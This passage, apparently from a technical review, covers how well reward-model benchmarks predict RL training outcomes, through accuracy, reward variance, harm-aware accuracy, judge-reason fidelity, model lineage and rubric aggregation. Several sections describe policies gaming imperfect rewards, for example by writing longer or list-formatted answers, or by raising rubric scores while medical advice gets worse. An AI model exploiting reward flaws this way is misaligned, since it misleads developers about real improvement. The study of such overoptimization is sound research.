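|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
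| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column is the normalised drop ratio that this model predicts. The best of 16 normally distributed values is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If $\sigma_r = \sigma = 1$, the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the top-scoring response scores 2.50 above the mean. Half of that, 1.25, is a gain in golden reward. Choosing by golden reward would have gained 1.77, so choosing by the reward model's scores achieves 71% of the possible gain.

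In this model, accuracy alone determines the result of best-of-n. Two reward models with the same accuracy have the same $d$, so they keep the same share of the gain. The golden reward never falls as the policy samples more responses, because each extra point of score raises it by $d$ points.

### Where real reward models depart from the formula

When Wen and colleagues compared the predicted curve with their best-of-n results, some pairs of reward models were far from the curve. As n grew, the golden reward hardly fell when the judge was the reward model trained on clean labels, but it fell for nearly every substitute when the judge was the model trained on 15% flipped labels, even though some pairs in the two experiments had similar accuracy. Independent noise can't produce that fall. It also can't explain why some rank bins predicted results better than others, because with independent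 noise every bin would put the reward models in the same order.

These reward models differed only in random label flips, so they should have been unusually close to the noise model. But a network gives similar responses similar scores, so even when its training labels are flipped at random, it tends to misjudge similar responses together instead of making independent errors on each. A policy can then move towards a whole group of responses that the reward model overrates.

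Results with public reward models can differ much more from the formula's predictions. Shang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with two reward models that had almost the same accuracy on the training prompts, 82.8% for InternLM2-1.8B and 82.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B. The formula gives a $d$ of about 0.73 for both, which would keep roughly 85% of the golden gain under best-of-n. In RL, the policy's golden reward rose by 0.39 with the Skywork model and fell by 1.95 with the InternLM2 model. A GPT model preferred the InternLM2-trained policy's answers to those from before training only 0.9% of the time.

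InternLM2-1.8B was ruinous for the first policy, but when Shang and colleagues trained another policy of the same size, OLMo-2-1B-SFT, with each of 13 reward models, it produced the largest golden gain. Its accuracy was 82.8% in both cases because they measured it on the same responses from other models. A single accuracy figure like this can't show how much a reward model's effect depends on the policy.

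### Reward variance

Accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between two such scores:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

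Suppose one reward model scores three equally likely responses 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both models rank every pair the same way, so their accuracies are equal. But the first model's scores give advantages of 0.4, 0 and −0.4, while the second's give advantages of only 0.01, 0 and −0.01, which are a very weak training signal for RL.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the policy's expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

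$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

In the example, the variances differ by a factor of 1,600, so this minimum is about 12 times higher for the second reward model. The minimum applies to both the golden reward and the reward used in training. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but it covers any language model that generates text token by token.

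Multiplying the second model's scores by 40 would give it the same variance and the same advantages as the first, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on a common scale, a reward model can have low variance for a particular policy if it separates excellent answers from nonsense but gives nearly the same score to everything the policy usually writes. Scaling up its scores is unlikely to help, because RL estimates the gradient from samples, and scaling amplifies the sampling noise along with the signal. In preliminary experiments, scaling up the scores didn't change the trends.

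A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce a given golden gain, and an almost completely inaccurate one that produces it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one excellent response much higher than the rest and ranks all the others in reverse. With 1,000 possible responses, it correctly ranks only the 999 pairs that include the excellent response, out of 499,500, so its accuracy is 0.2%. RL still moves the policy towards the excellent response, at a speed that depends on that response's initial probability.

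No real reward model looks like this, and the theorem is not an argument against accuracy. Razin and colleagues point out that accurate reward models are usually harder to exploit over a long training run. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible one for that method.

### How well variance predicts results

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used their five reward models for Pythia-2.8B, whose training data contained different shares of on-policy pairs. They made a sixth by compressing the golden reward's scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but gave nearly equal scores to all outputs. The ranks in the table follow from the rank correlations they report.

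| Reward model | Reward variance | Rank by golden gain after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 3 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 4 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 6 |
| Perfectly accurate, compressed | 0.111 | 5 |

Ranking the six reward models by variance gave the same order as ranking them by how fast the training reward rose. Variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in golden reward, and the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

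With six reward models, the 95% interval around 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. The five trained reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's own responses, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. The evidence that variance matters separately comes from the compressed model, which ranked every pair correctly but beat only one of the others. Its result shows that very low variance can cancel out the benefit of perfect accuracy, but it is weak evidence about the smaller differences in variance among ordinary reward models.

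The golden reward had a variance of only 0.256, lower than that of any of the five trained reward models. During the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model raised the golden reward faster than training on the golden reward directly. With longer training, however, the golden reward of policies trained on imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and in some cases it fell. A benchmark that weights variance heavily may therefore suit short runs better than long ones.

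Variance also explains why no single reward model is best for every policy. Suppose reward model A gives a high score only to excellent response A, reward model B gives a high score only to excellent response B, and each gives everything else the same low score. If a policy sometimes produces response A but almost never response B, reward model B gives nearly all of its samples the same score, and the policy learns almost nothing. Reward model B is the better choice for a policy that sometimes produces response B but almost never response A. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this in which both policies start with the same expected golden reward, so the difference doesn't depend on one policy being stronger.

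They then trained several Pythia and Llama-3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. Different policies made their largest gains in golden reward with different reward models. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, gave rewards with the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own reward the most. It didn't produce the largest gains in golden reward, because much of what it rewarded wasn't real improvement.

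Reward variance is most useful as a second check after accuracy. A team can measure it by sampling about ten responses per prompt from its own policy and scoring them with each candidate reward model, which takes very little compute compared with an RL run. If two candidates have similar accuracy but one gives the policy's responses to a prompt nearly the same score, the other is probably the safer choice.

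### Errors that harm, errors that don't

Variance summarises all of a policy's responses in one number. Shang and colleagues instead examine which individual reward model errors would slow the rise in golden reward. In their analysis, an error's effect depends on how good the response is, how the reward model scores it, and how often the policy produces it.

| Response | Score it receives | Likely effect |
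|---|---|---|
| Poor | Higher than the best response | Harmful, because the policy learns to produce it |
| Poor, but more common than the best response | Above average, below the best response | Harmful, because the policy stalls around it |
| Any except the best | Wrong, but below the policy's average | Harmless |
| One the policy almost never produces | Any wrong score | Harmless |
| Mediocre, but more common than the best response | Too low | Helpful |

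The surprising result in the last row follows from how RL shares out probability. In Shang and colleagues' simplified policy, if the responses have unrelated features, the push on each response is its probability times its advantage. One of their simulations has five possible responses. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%, a mediocre one has 0.8 and 50%, and three bad ones have −1 and 15% each. The average reward is initially 0.

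| Response | Push under the true rewards | Push if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.05 | 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.50 × (−0.1) = −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 0.15 × (−1.0) = −0.15 | 0.15 × (−0.1) = −0.015 |

Under the true rewards, the mediocre response gets eight times the push of the best one. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the best response becomes less likely at first. The policy soon gives the mediocre response nearly every time, and then improves very slowly, because the best response is now rare and its reward is only 0.2 above the average. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response gets a positive push, and the policy moves straight to it.

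Reward variance measured before training would have wrongly predicted faster training under the true rewards here. It is 0.82 under the true rewards and 0.19 under the wrong ones, yet the wrong ones train the policy faster. Shang and colleagues explain that variance under the true rewards collapses later, once the policy has settled on the mediocre response, so measuring it before training doesn't reveal the collapse.

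They also prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough. If $p$ is that response's starting probability, training on the true rewards takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$, while training with the mediocre response marked down takes at most on the order of $p^{-1}$. The exponents are close, so making the best response ten trillion times rarer raises the guaranteed ratio between the two times only tenfold. The evidence that the pull matters at ordinary probabilities comes more from the simulations than from the theorem.

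Whether an error helps also depends on how similar the responses are. Learning to produce the mediocre response can bring the policy closer to the best one if the two are similar, and giving it a low score may then do harm. An almost correct proof could be a useful step towards a correct one, but a polite refusal to attempt the proof probably isn't.

Shang and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb and making each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When they gave half the reward for each instruction, the policy learned only the easier one. When they rewarded only responses that followed both, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Partial credit worked well when the two instructions were about equally hard at the start of training.

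### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turn part of this theory into a metric. Harm-aware accuracy forgives a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average for that prompt, since training won't make such a response more likely in most cases. For a prompt with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected responses $y_1^-, \ldots, y_K^-$, the reward model gets credit if

$$\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\big\{\, r(x, y^+),\ \bar{V}(x) \,\big\},$$

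where $\bar{V}(x)$ is the average score of ten responses sampled from the policy. Ordinary accuracy uses $r(x,y^+)$ alone on the right. In this example, the policy's average score is 1.0 on all four prompts.

| Chosen response's score | Rejected response's score | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.2 | Right | Right |
| 1.4 | 0.9 | Right | Right |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Wrong | Right |
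| 0.8 | 1.5 | Wrong | Wrong |

Ordinary accuracy is 50% and harm-aware accuracy is 75%. In the third row, training would make both responses less common, so their order hardly matters. In the fourth, it would make the worse response more common.

The metric can overrate a reward model. Making the chosen response in the third row less likely would be a serious mistake if it were the best answer the policy could give, but a preference pair shows only that it is better than the rejected response. A reward model that scored every response in the evaluation set below the policy's average would get 100%, regardless of how it ranked them. This could happen if the reward model strongly favoured the policy's own style.

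To test the metric, Shang and colleagues trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, using RLOO on about 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They ran each combination three times, and ArmoRM supplied the golden reward. The table shows how well each kind of accuracy predicted the average golden gain. The Spearman correlations and regrets come from the published results for the individual reward models. Regret is the percentage of the best reward model's golden gain that a team would lose by choosing the most accurate one instead.

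| Policy | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, ordinary | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | about 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy did better than ranking accuracy on the two Llama policies. On OLMo, both correlations were negative and the regret got worse. On Qwen, the two metrics were identical for ten of the 13 reward models. Qwen3-1.7B-Base has had no instruction training, so its average response probably scored below nearly everything in the evaluation set, which left almost no errors for harm-aware accuracy to ignore. Harm-aware accuracy can help only when the policy is at least about as good as the models that wrote the evaluation responses.

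Shang and colleagues describe the correlations as weak, below 0.4 and sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, even a correlation of 0.4 has a confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so none of these results is clearly different from zero. The zero regrets on the Llama policies both come from choosing the same reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B. Ordinary accuracy ranked that model second of the 13, behind Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, so with a slightly different evaluation set, ordinary accuracy could have chosen it too.

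Harm-aware accuracy also did not predict the worst failure. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, InternLM2-1.8B, which ruined the policy, had the same harm-aware accuracy (85.0%) as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which trained a good one. Rank correlation and regret barely reflect such a failure, since a reward model that ruins the policy simply ranks last. Avoiding that outcome may matter more to a developer than choosing correctly among the other reward models, whose golden gains on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct ranged only from 0.35 to 0.46.

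Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to pairs that the policy is likely to produce. Each pair's weight is the product of its two responses' probabilities, each averaged over tokens with a geometric mean so that long responses aren't penalized for their length. A pair with average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 gets a weight of 0.20, while a pair with 0.3 and 0.2 gets 0.06. The weights didn't help consistently. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they raised the correlation for ordinary accuracy from −0.12 to 0.02 but lowered it for harm-aware accuracy from about 0.4 to 0.33. Shang and colleagues conclude that unlikely responses weren't the main reason accuracy predicted so poorly in these experiments. They suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the golden reward, which may limit how well any metric based only on rankings can predict results.

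### Checking a judge's reasons

A generative reward model ranks responses and also writes out its reasons. Lai and colleagues used these reasons to explain why RRM-32B ruined a policy that Qwen3-14B improved, even though the two judges had similar accuracy. In their example, a user is upset after freezing during a presentation. A judge correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but the reason it gives is that the sympathetic answer has a bulleted list. If that is the judge's real criterion, a policy trained on its verdicts will learn to write lists.

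To measure this, they had Gemini-3-Pro write reference reasons for the preference pairs in three benchmarks. For each verdict, the same model picked out the decisive points in the reference and checked whether the judge's explanation mentioned them. Lai and colleagues call a right verdict with the wrong reasons spuriously correct. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons are right:

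$$\text{fidelity score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious share of correct verdicts}).$$

On HelpSteer3, a set of pairs with written human comments, RRM-32B had an accuracy of 74.7%, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts were spurious, so its fidelity score was 30.6%. Qwen3-14B had an accuracy of 74.1%, but only 40.0% of its correct verdicts were spurious, so its fidelity score was 44.5%. The two judges' fidelity scores differ by 14 points, although their accuracies are almost equal.

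Lai and colleagues trained a Qwen3-8B policy by PPO with each of seven judges and averaged each policy's results on eight tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and chat. The table shows the Pearson correlations between the judges' benchmark scores and these averages.

| Benchmark | Verdicts only (accuracy) | Verdicts and reasons (fidelity score) |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 |
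| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.220 | 0.963 |

One judge, RRM-32B, accounts for much of this contrast. Without it, the HelpSteer3 correlations become 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score, and six judges are too few to distinguish between those. The fidelity score did identify the judge that ruined the policy trained with it, which harm-aware accuracy failed to do with InternLM2-1.8B. But the evidence for checking reasons is still weak among judges that don't fail badly.

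The cleanest comparison is between two judges that Lai and colleagues trained from Qwen3-8B on the same preference pairs. Training rewarded the first judge for every correct verdict. The second was trained with their R-Align method, which rewarded a correct verdict only if the judge's reasons also matched the reference. The judges' accuracies differed by less than a point on all three benchmarks, but on HelpSteer3 the fidelity score was 40.4% for the first judge and 47.8% for the R-Align judge. The policy trained with the first judge averaged 57.6, and the one trained with the R-Align judge averaged 59.7. The R-Align judge's policy did better on most of the tests, including both AIME mathematics tests, but worse on instruction following, scoring 26.9 against 30.3.

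Rewarding a judge only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that rested on spurious reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained with the new judge scored 59.4, and the one trained with the original judge scored 59.1, a smaller difference than one would expect from the gain in accuracy alone.

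The policy is trained without access to the judge's reasons. Its reward is +1 if the judge prefers its response to a reference response and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length. The reasons can therefore predict the results of training only by indicating how the judge will rule on responses outside the benchmark. A judge that identifies the decisive flaw in one pair will probably identify similar flaws in the policy's new responses, while one that relies on formatting may be right only as long as the better-formatted responses are also the better ones.

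The method favors judges whose explanations resemble Gemini-3-Pro's, because that model both wrote the reference reasons and checked the judges' explanations. Gemini had the lowest spurious shares of any judge, between 1.6% and 5.6%. Human annotators mostly agreed with its checks (F1 score of 0.90), but they reviewed only 53 explanations, all from one judge. Some preferences also have more than one good reason, and the check may reject a valid one that the reference left out.

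A judge's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict. Developers can test this by changing the feature they suspect influenced it, for example by removing a bulleted list from one of the answers, and running the judge again.

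## How the training set-up changes what a benchmark predicts

A reward model's benchmark score can predict its results well in one use and badly in another. Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results from best-of-16 sampling and PPO. Across 113 reward models, the scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. PPO takes far more compute, so they ran it with only 17 reward models, all of which they had trained themselves. They had deliberately made three of these bad. For the other 14, the individual scores correlate at 0.65 with best-of-16 results and −0.72 with PPO results.

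### The same reward models under best-of-16 and PPO

Both experiments started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Later versions of the model add DPO and then RL. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data, which most of the reward models had also been trained on. The PPO column in the table shows the average score on nine tests, where the starting policy averaged 54.1 before PPO. The best-of-16 column uses a different set of seven tests, so the two columns aren't comparable.

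| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same line as the policy, familiar prompts* | | | | |
| Tulu 8B RL | Both | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Both | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 8B RL | Both | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
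| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| *The same, with flipped labels* | | | | |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Tulu | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| *Different line or unfamiliar prompts* | | | | |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
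| Llama 8B Instruct | Both | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

In the first group, RewardBench 2 scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but PPO results range only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5. These differences in PPO results could be noise, because two pairs of reward models in the table have the same starting model, data, learning rate and number of epochs, yet their PPO results differ by 0.8 and 1.3 points. The benchmark is more informative below 50, where the three reward models with flipped labels trained clearly worse policies.

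Malik and colleagues' measurement of PPO results may also have made the differences between reward models look smaller. For each reward model, they reported the best intermediate checkpoint over a range of training settings. A policy that peaked at 60 and then fell to 50 would count as 60, so overoptimization late in a run would not show. A team that trains for a fixed number of steps could see larger differences between the same reward models. The policy and data may also limit the scores, because DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3.

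The last group explains the negative correlation. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score, 72.6, gave the best result in the table under best-of-16. Under PPO, however, its policy scored 54.5, barely above the starting point. Choosing the reward model by benchmark score would therefore have had a selection regret of zero for best-of-16 and 6.2 points for PPO, where the largest possible gain was 6.6 points.

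Other benchmarks fail in the same way. The original RewardBench scores all five reward models in the last group above all nine in the first, but all five lead to worse PPO results than any of the nine. With the flipped-label models left out again, its correlation with PPO results is −0.81. For PPE's human preference pairs, the correlation is −0.29. Shang and colleagues also found a negative correlation between RewardBench 2 accuracy and results in their own RL experiments, which used different policies and mostly different reward models.

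### Model lineage and training prompts

Malik and colleagues attribute the largest drops to lineage, the series of training stages that produced a model. They think a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. The gap remained when they repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

Malik and colleagues compared closely related lineages. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same base model and differ only in their later training. PPO is harder to implement when the reward model and the policy use different tokenizers, so they left out reward models whose tokenizer didn't match the policy's. The result is therefore based on one policy and three reward models built from one other model, and it doesn't show what happens with a completely different family.

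One possible cause is that reward models favour text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues had their reward models rank eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu responses slightly higher than Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models did, and the same pattern held for the other families.

A Llama-based reward model may prefer responses that resemble Llama's style. This wouldn't affect PPO if it lowered the score of every response from the policy by the same amount, since taking 0.5 off every score leaves the advantages unchanged. But if some responses resemble Llama's style more than others, the reward model may score them higher, and PPO can then push the policy towards that style without improving its answers. Best-of-16 can also pick these responses, but it doesn't make them more common because it doesn't update the policy.

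The critic could be another cause. Some PPO set-ups, including InstructGPT's, initialize the critic with the reward model's weights, so changing the reward model also changes the critic. Running PPO with different reward models but the same initial critic would separate the two effects.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO, the best two of nine reward models were from the InternLM2 family, ahead of three built on Llama 3 or 3.1, although the differences were small. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, a Llama-based reward model was best for both Llama policies, but an InternLM2 model was best for OLMo. If a reward model comes from a different model family than the policy, that is a good reason to run a short PPO test before committing to it, but not enough to rule it out.

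The last two rows of the table show a smaller drop. These reward models started from the same model as the policy but were trained only on Skywork data, and the resulting policies scored 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between the reward models' training prompts and the PPO prompts. Adding the Tulu data to the Skywork data brought scores back to about 60.

The two datasets also differ in their responses and size, so the prompts may not be the whole explanation. The Tulu data includes responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, so reward models trained on it were trained on some of the policy's own outputs. It is also more than three times as large, with 270,000 pairs against 80,000. A cleaner test would train reward models of equal size on equal amounts of data, using the Tulu prompts but responses from other language models.

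### Copying the recipe instead of the checkpoint

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, including its preference data and training settings, rather than download its trained weights. Developers apply the recipe to a model from the same lineage as the policy, ideally adding preference pairs on the prompts they plan to use for RL.

Their table contains a fairly direct test of this advice. They trained reward models from Llama 8B Instruct and Tulu 8B SFT on both datasets, with the same learning rate and one epoch. The two Llama-based models scored 72.6 and 72.1 on RewardBench 2, and their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8. The Tulu-based model scored only 68.0, but its policy scored 60.4. A developer who copied the recipe would have got a lower benchmark score but a much better policy.

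When the lineage and prompts matched, every recipe that scored about 50 or more gave nearly the same PPO result, so the table doesn't show that the best recipe beats an average one. Following the advice avoids a bad mismatch, but RewardBench 2 may offer little help in choosing between decent recipes, at least for this policy and these tests.

Benchmark maintainers could make recipes easier to compare by listing each reward model's base model and training data, and by including several recipes applied to the same base model. Public rankings can otherwise be hard to interpret. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench were built directly or indirectly on the same base model or had very similar training data. A developer whose policy descends from a different base model would learn little from how those 16 rank.

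### Reward model size and training stability

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* shows how much a result can depend on the RL settings. NVIDIA trained reward models of four sizes from Qwen2.5-Instruct, then used them with GRPO to train AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Training with the largest reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard after a correction for style, and a score about 3 points higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, than training with the smallest.

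| Reward model size | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 92.0 |
| 14 billion | 93.2 |
| 32 billion | 93.6 |
| 72 billion | 95.2 |

A developer choosing among these four by RewardBench score would have made the right choice. But a 3-point difference would not have shown how the smallest model would fail. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, and correcting for style lowered its ArenaHard score substantially. With the 72-billion-parameter model, answer length stayed much more stable. The NVIDIA researchers suspect that above about 90 on RewardBench, weaknesses like this matter more than a further gain in score.

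Some of the damage depended on how the training algorithm averaged its updates. Token-level averaging gives every token in a batch equal weight, so a 900-token answer has nine times the influence of a 100-token one, while sequence-level averaging gives both answers equal influence. The table shows the results for the smallest reward model at the best checkpoint before training collapsed. Reward shaping standardizes the scores within each group of responses and limits extreme values.

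| Set-up with the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Best checkpoint (step) | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level averaging | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Sequence-level averaging | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Sequence-level averaging and reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Every row uses the same reward model, so the benchmark score is also the same. Yet changing the set-up raised the ArenaHard score by 4 points and kept training stable for almost three times as long. The last change raised the uncorrected score but lowered the corrected one, so some of the apparent improvement probably came from style.

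With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, these techniques made little difference. The policy scored 90.0 on ArenaHard with all of them, including a KL penalty, and 91.0 with token-level averaging but no penalty or shaping. This comparison used a different, stronger policy, so the reward model's size may not be the only reason. Still, a developer with a small reward model should be more cautious about predictions from someone else's set-up.

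*Nemotron-Cascade* also weakens the case for matching lineages. Its main policy started from Qwen3-8B-Base and its reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, yet RLHF raised the policy's ArenaHard score from 70.0 to 90.1. The paper had tried building reward models on Qwen3, but they scored lower on RewardBench than those built on Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

The same run lowered the policy's score on IFEval, a test of strict instruction following, from 70.8 to 50.1. The researchers attribute the drop to the reward model favouring qualities that people like but that can conflict with exact constraints, and to some training prompts resembling those in IFEval. Whether this was a good reward model depends on which of the two tests resembles the RL test set.

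The researchers took the RL prompts from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also removed mathematics prompts, because including them had lowered the AIME 2025 score by about 2 points. The instability with unfamiliar prompts agrees with Malik and colleagues' finding about prompts, but the researchers give no figures for those runs.

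Reusing prompts in this way changes what a benchmark should test. RewardBench 2 uses mostly unseen prompts, so it measures how well a reward model handles new prompts. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the reward model had to score new responses to prompts it had been trained on. A team that plans to reuse prompts should include some of them in its evaluation set, with fresh responses from the policy, because accuracy on the original training pairs would mostly reflect memorization.

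### Tuning a benchmark to one outcome

Kim and colleagues warn against adjusting a benchmark solely to predict γ, their measure of overoptimization, as well as possible. With MetaMATH-Mistral-7B as the policy, design O (strict accuracy) had an r² of 0.94 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results. Design P, which uses the matrix score on the same solutions, matched γ less closely (0.89) but predicted PPO results better (0.83).

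The paper describes a general pattern in which a closer match with γ improves the prediction of PPO results up to a point and then makes it worse. The decline among the closest matches depends mostly on design P. Apart from P, the five designs that matched γ best all have an r² with PPO results between 0.67 and 0.74, with no clear peak. The data are therefore better evidence that a closer match stops helping than that it does harm. Using design P instead of O also wouldn't have changed which reward model a developer chose here, because both rank the same three highest, in the same order, among the ten used for PPO.

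The warning makes sense even if we set aside those ten reward models, because γ depends on choices such as the RL algorithm and its settings, as Kim and colleagues point out. They computed γ from best-of-n sampling with particular policies, so a benchmark that reproduced it perfectly would also reproduce the peculiarities of that method and those policies. A benchmark tuned to one set of PPO runs would have the same problem.

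It is safer to compare designs by their lowest r² across several outcomes. For best-of-64 and PPO with each of Kim and colleagues' two policies, the lowest r² is 0.74 for design O and 0.82 for design P. This rule favors P, even though O predicts best-of-64 results better with both policies. The margin is uncertain because there are so few reward models, so the designer should check the choice on a policy and a training method that were not used to make it.

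### When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

With rubric rewards, developers also have to choose how to combine the verdicts on individual criteria. The usual rule is a weighted sum, which gives each answer the weighted share of criteria it meets. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the choice of rule by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions.

Suppose a rubric for an emergency has five equally weighted criteria: tell the user to call an ambulance, explain why, describe what to do while waiting, recommend rest, and recommend fluids. An answer that meets the first three scores 0.6, and an answer that meets all but the first scores 0.8. If the first three criteria count only when an answer meets all three, the first answer still scores 0.6, but the second drops to 0.4.

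The paper measured the trained policies on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A judge model not used in training assigned both scores.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| *None (policy before training)* | 26.6 | 54.1 |
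| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with failure conditions) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training with the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. The policy's answers became four times as long, and important advice in them was often hard to find. Making the answers 42% shorter barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in appropriateness. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of that drop. Even ProRubric, the paper's own method, left appropriateness 17 points below its starting level.

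A benchmark that tests only a judge's verdicts on single criteria would miss this problem. The weighted sum and the grouped version use the same judge and criteria, but the policies trained with them differ by 9 points in appropriateness. The benchmark therefore has to test the complete reward, including the rule for combining verdicts, on whole answers.

The paper also describes a test that needs no training, in which the researchers edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer with both edits would therefore probably score higher than the original. With grouped criteria, the first edit lowered the reward by 0.3. A benchmark designer can turn such edits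 into preference pairs, with the original answer as chosen and the edited one as rejected.

Across four fields, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. A rise in the rubric score can therefore accompany better answers in one field and much worse ones in another.

Whether training appears to have improved the policy can also depend on the judge. Two judge models compared answers from before and after training without a rubric. In medicine, both preferred the untrained policy, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one preferred the untrained policy in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. No benchmark score could predict both science results, so a team has to decide whose judgement it wants to predict before it builds the evaluation set.
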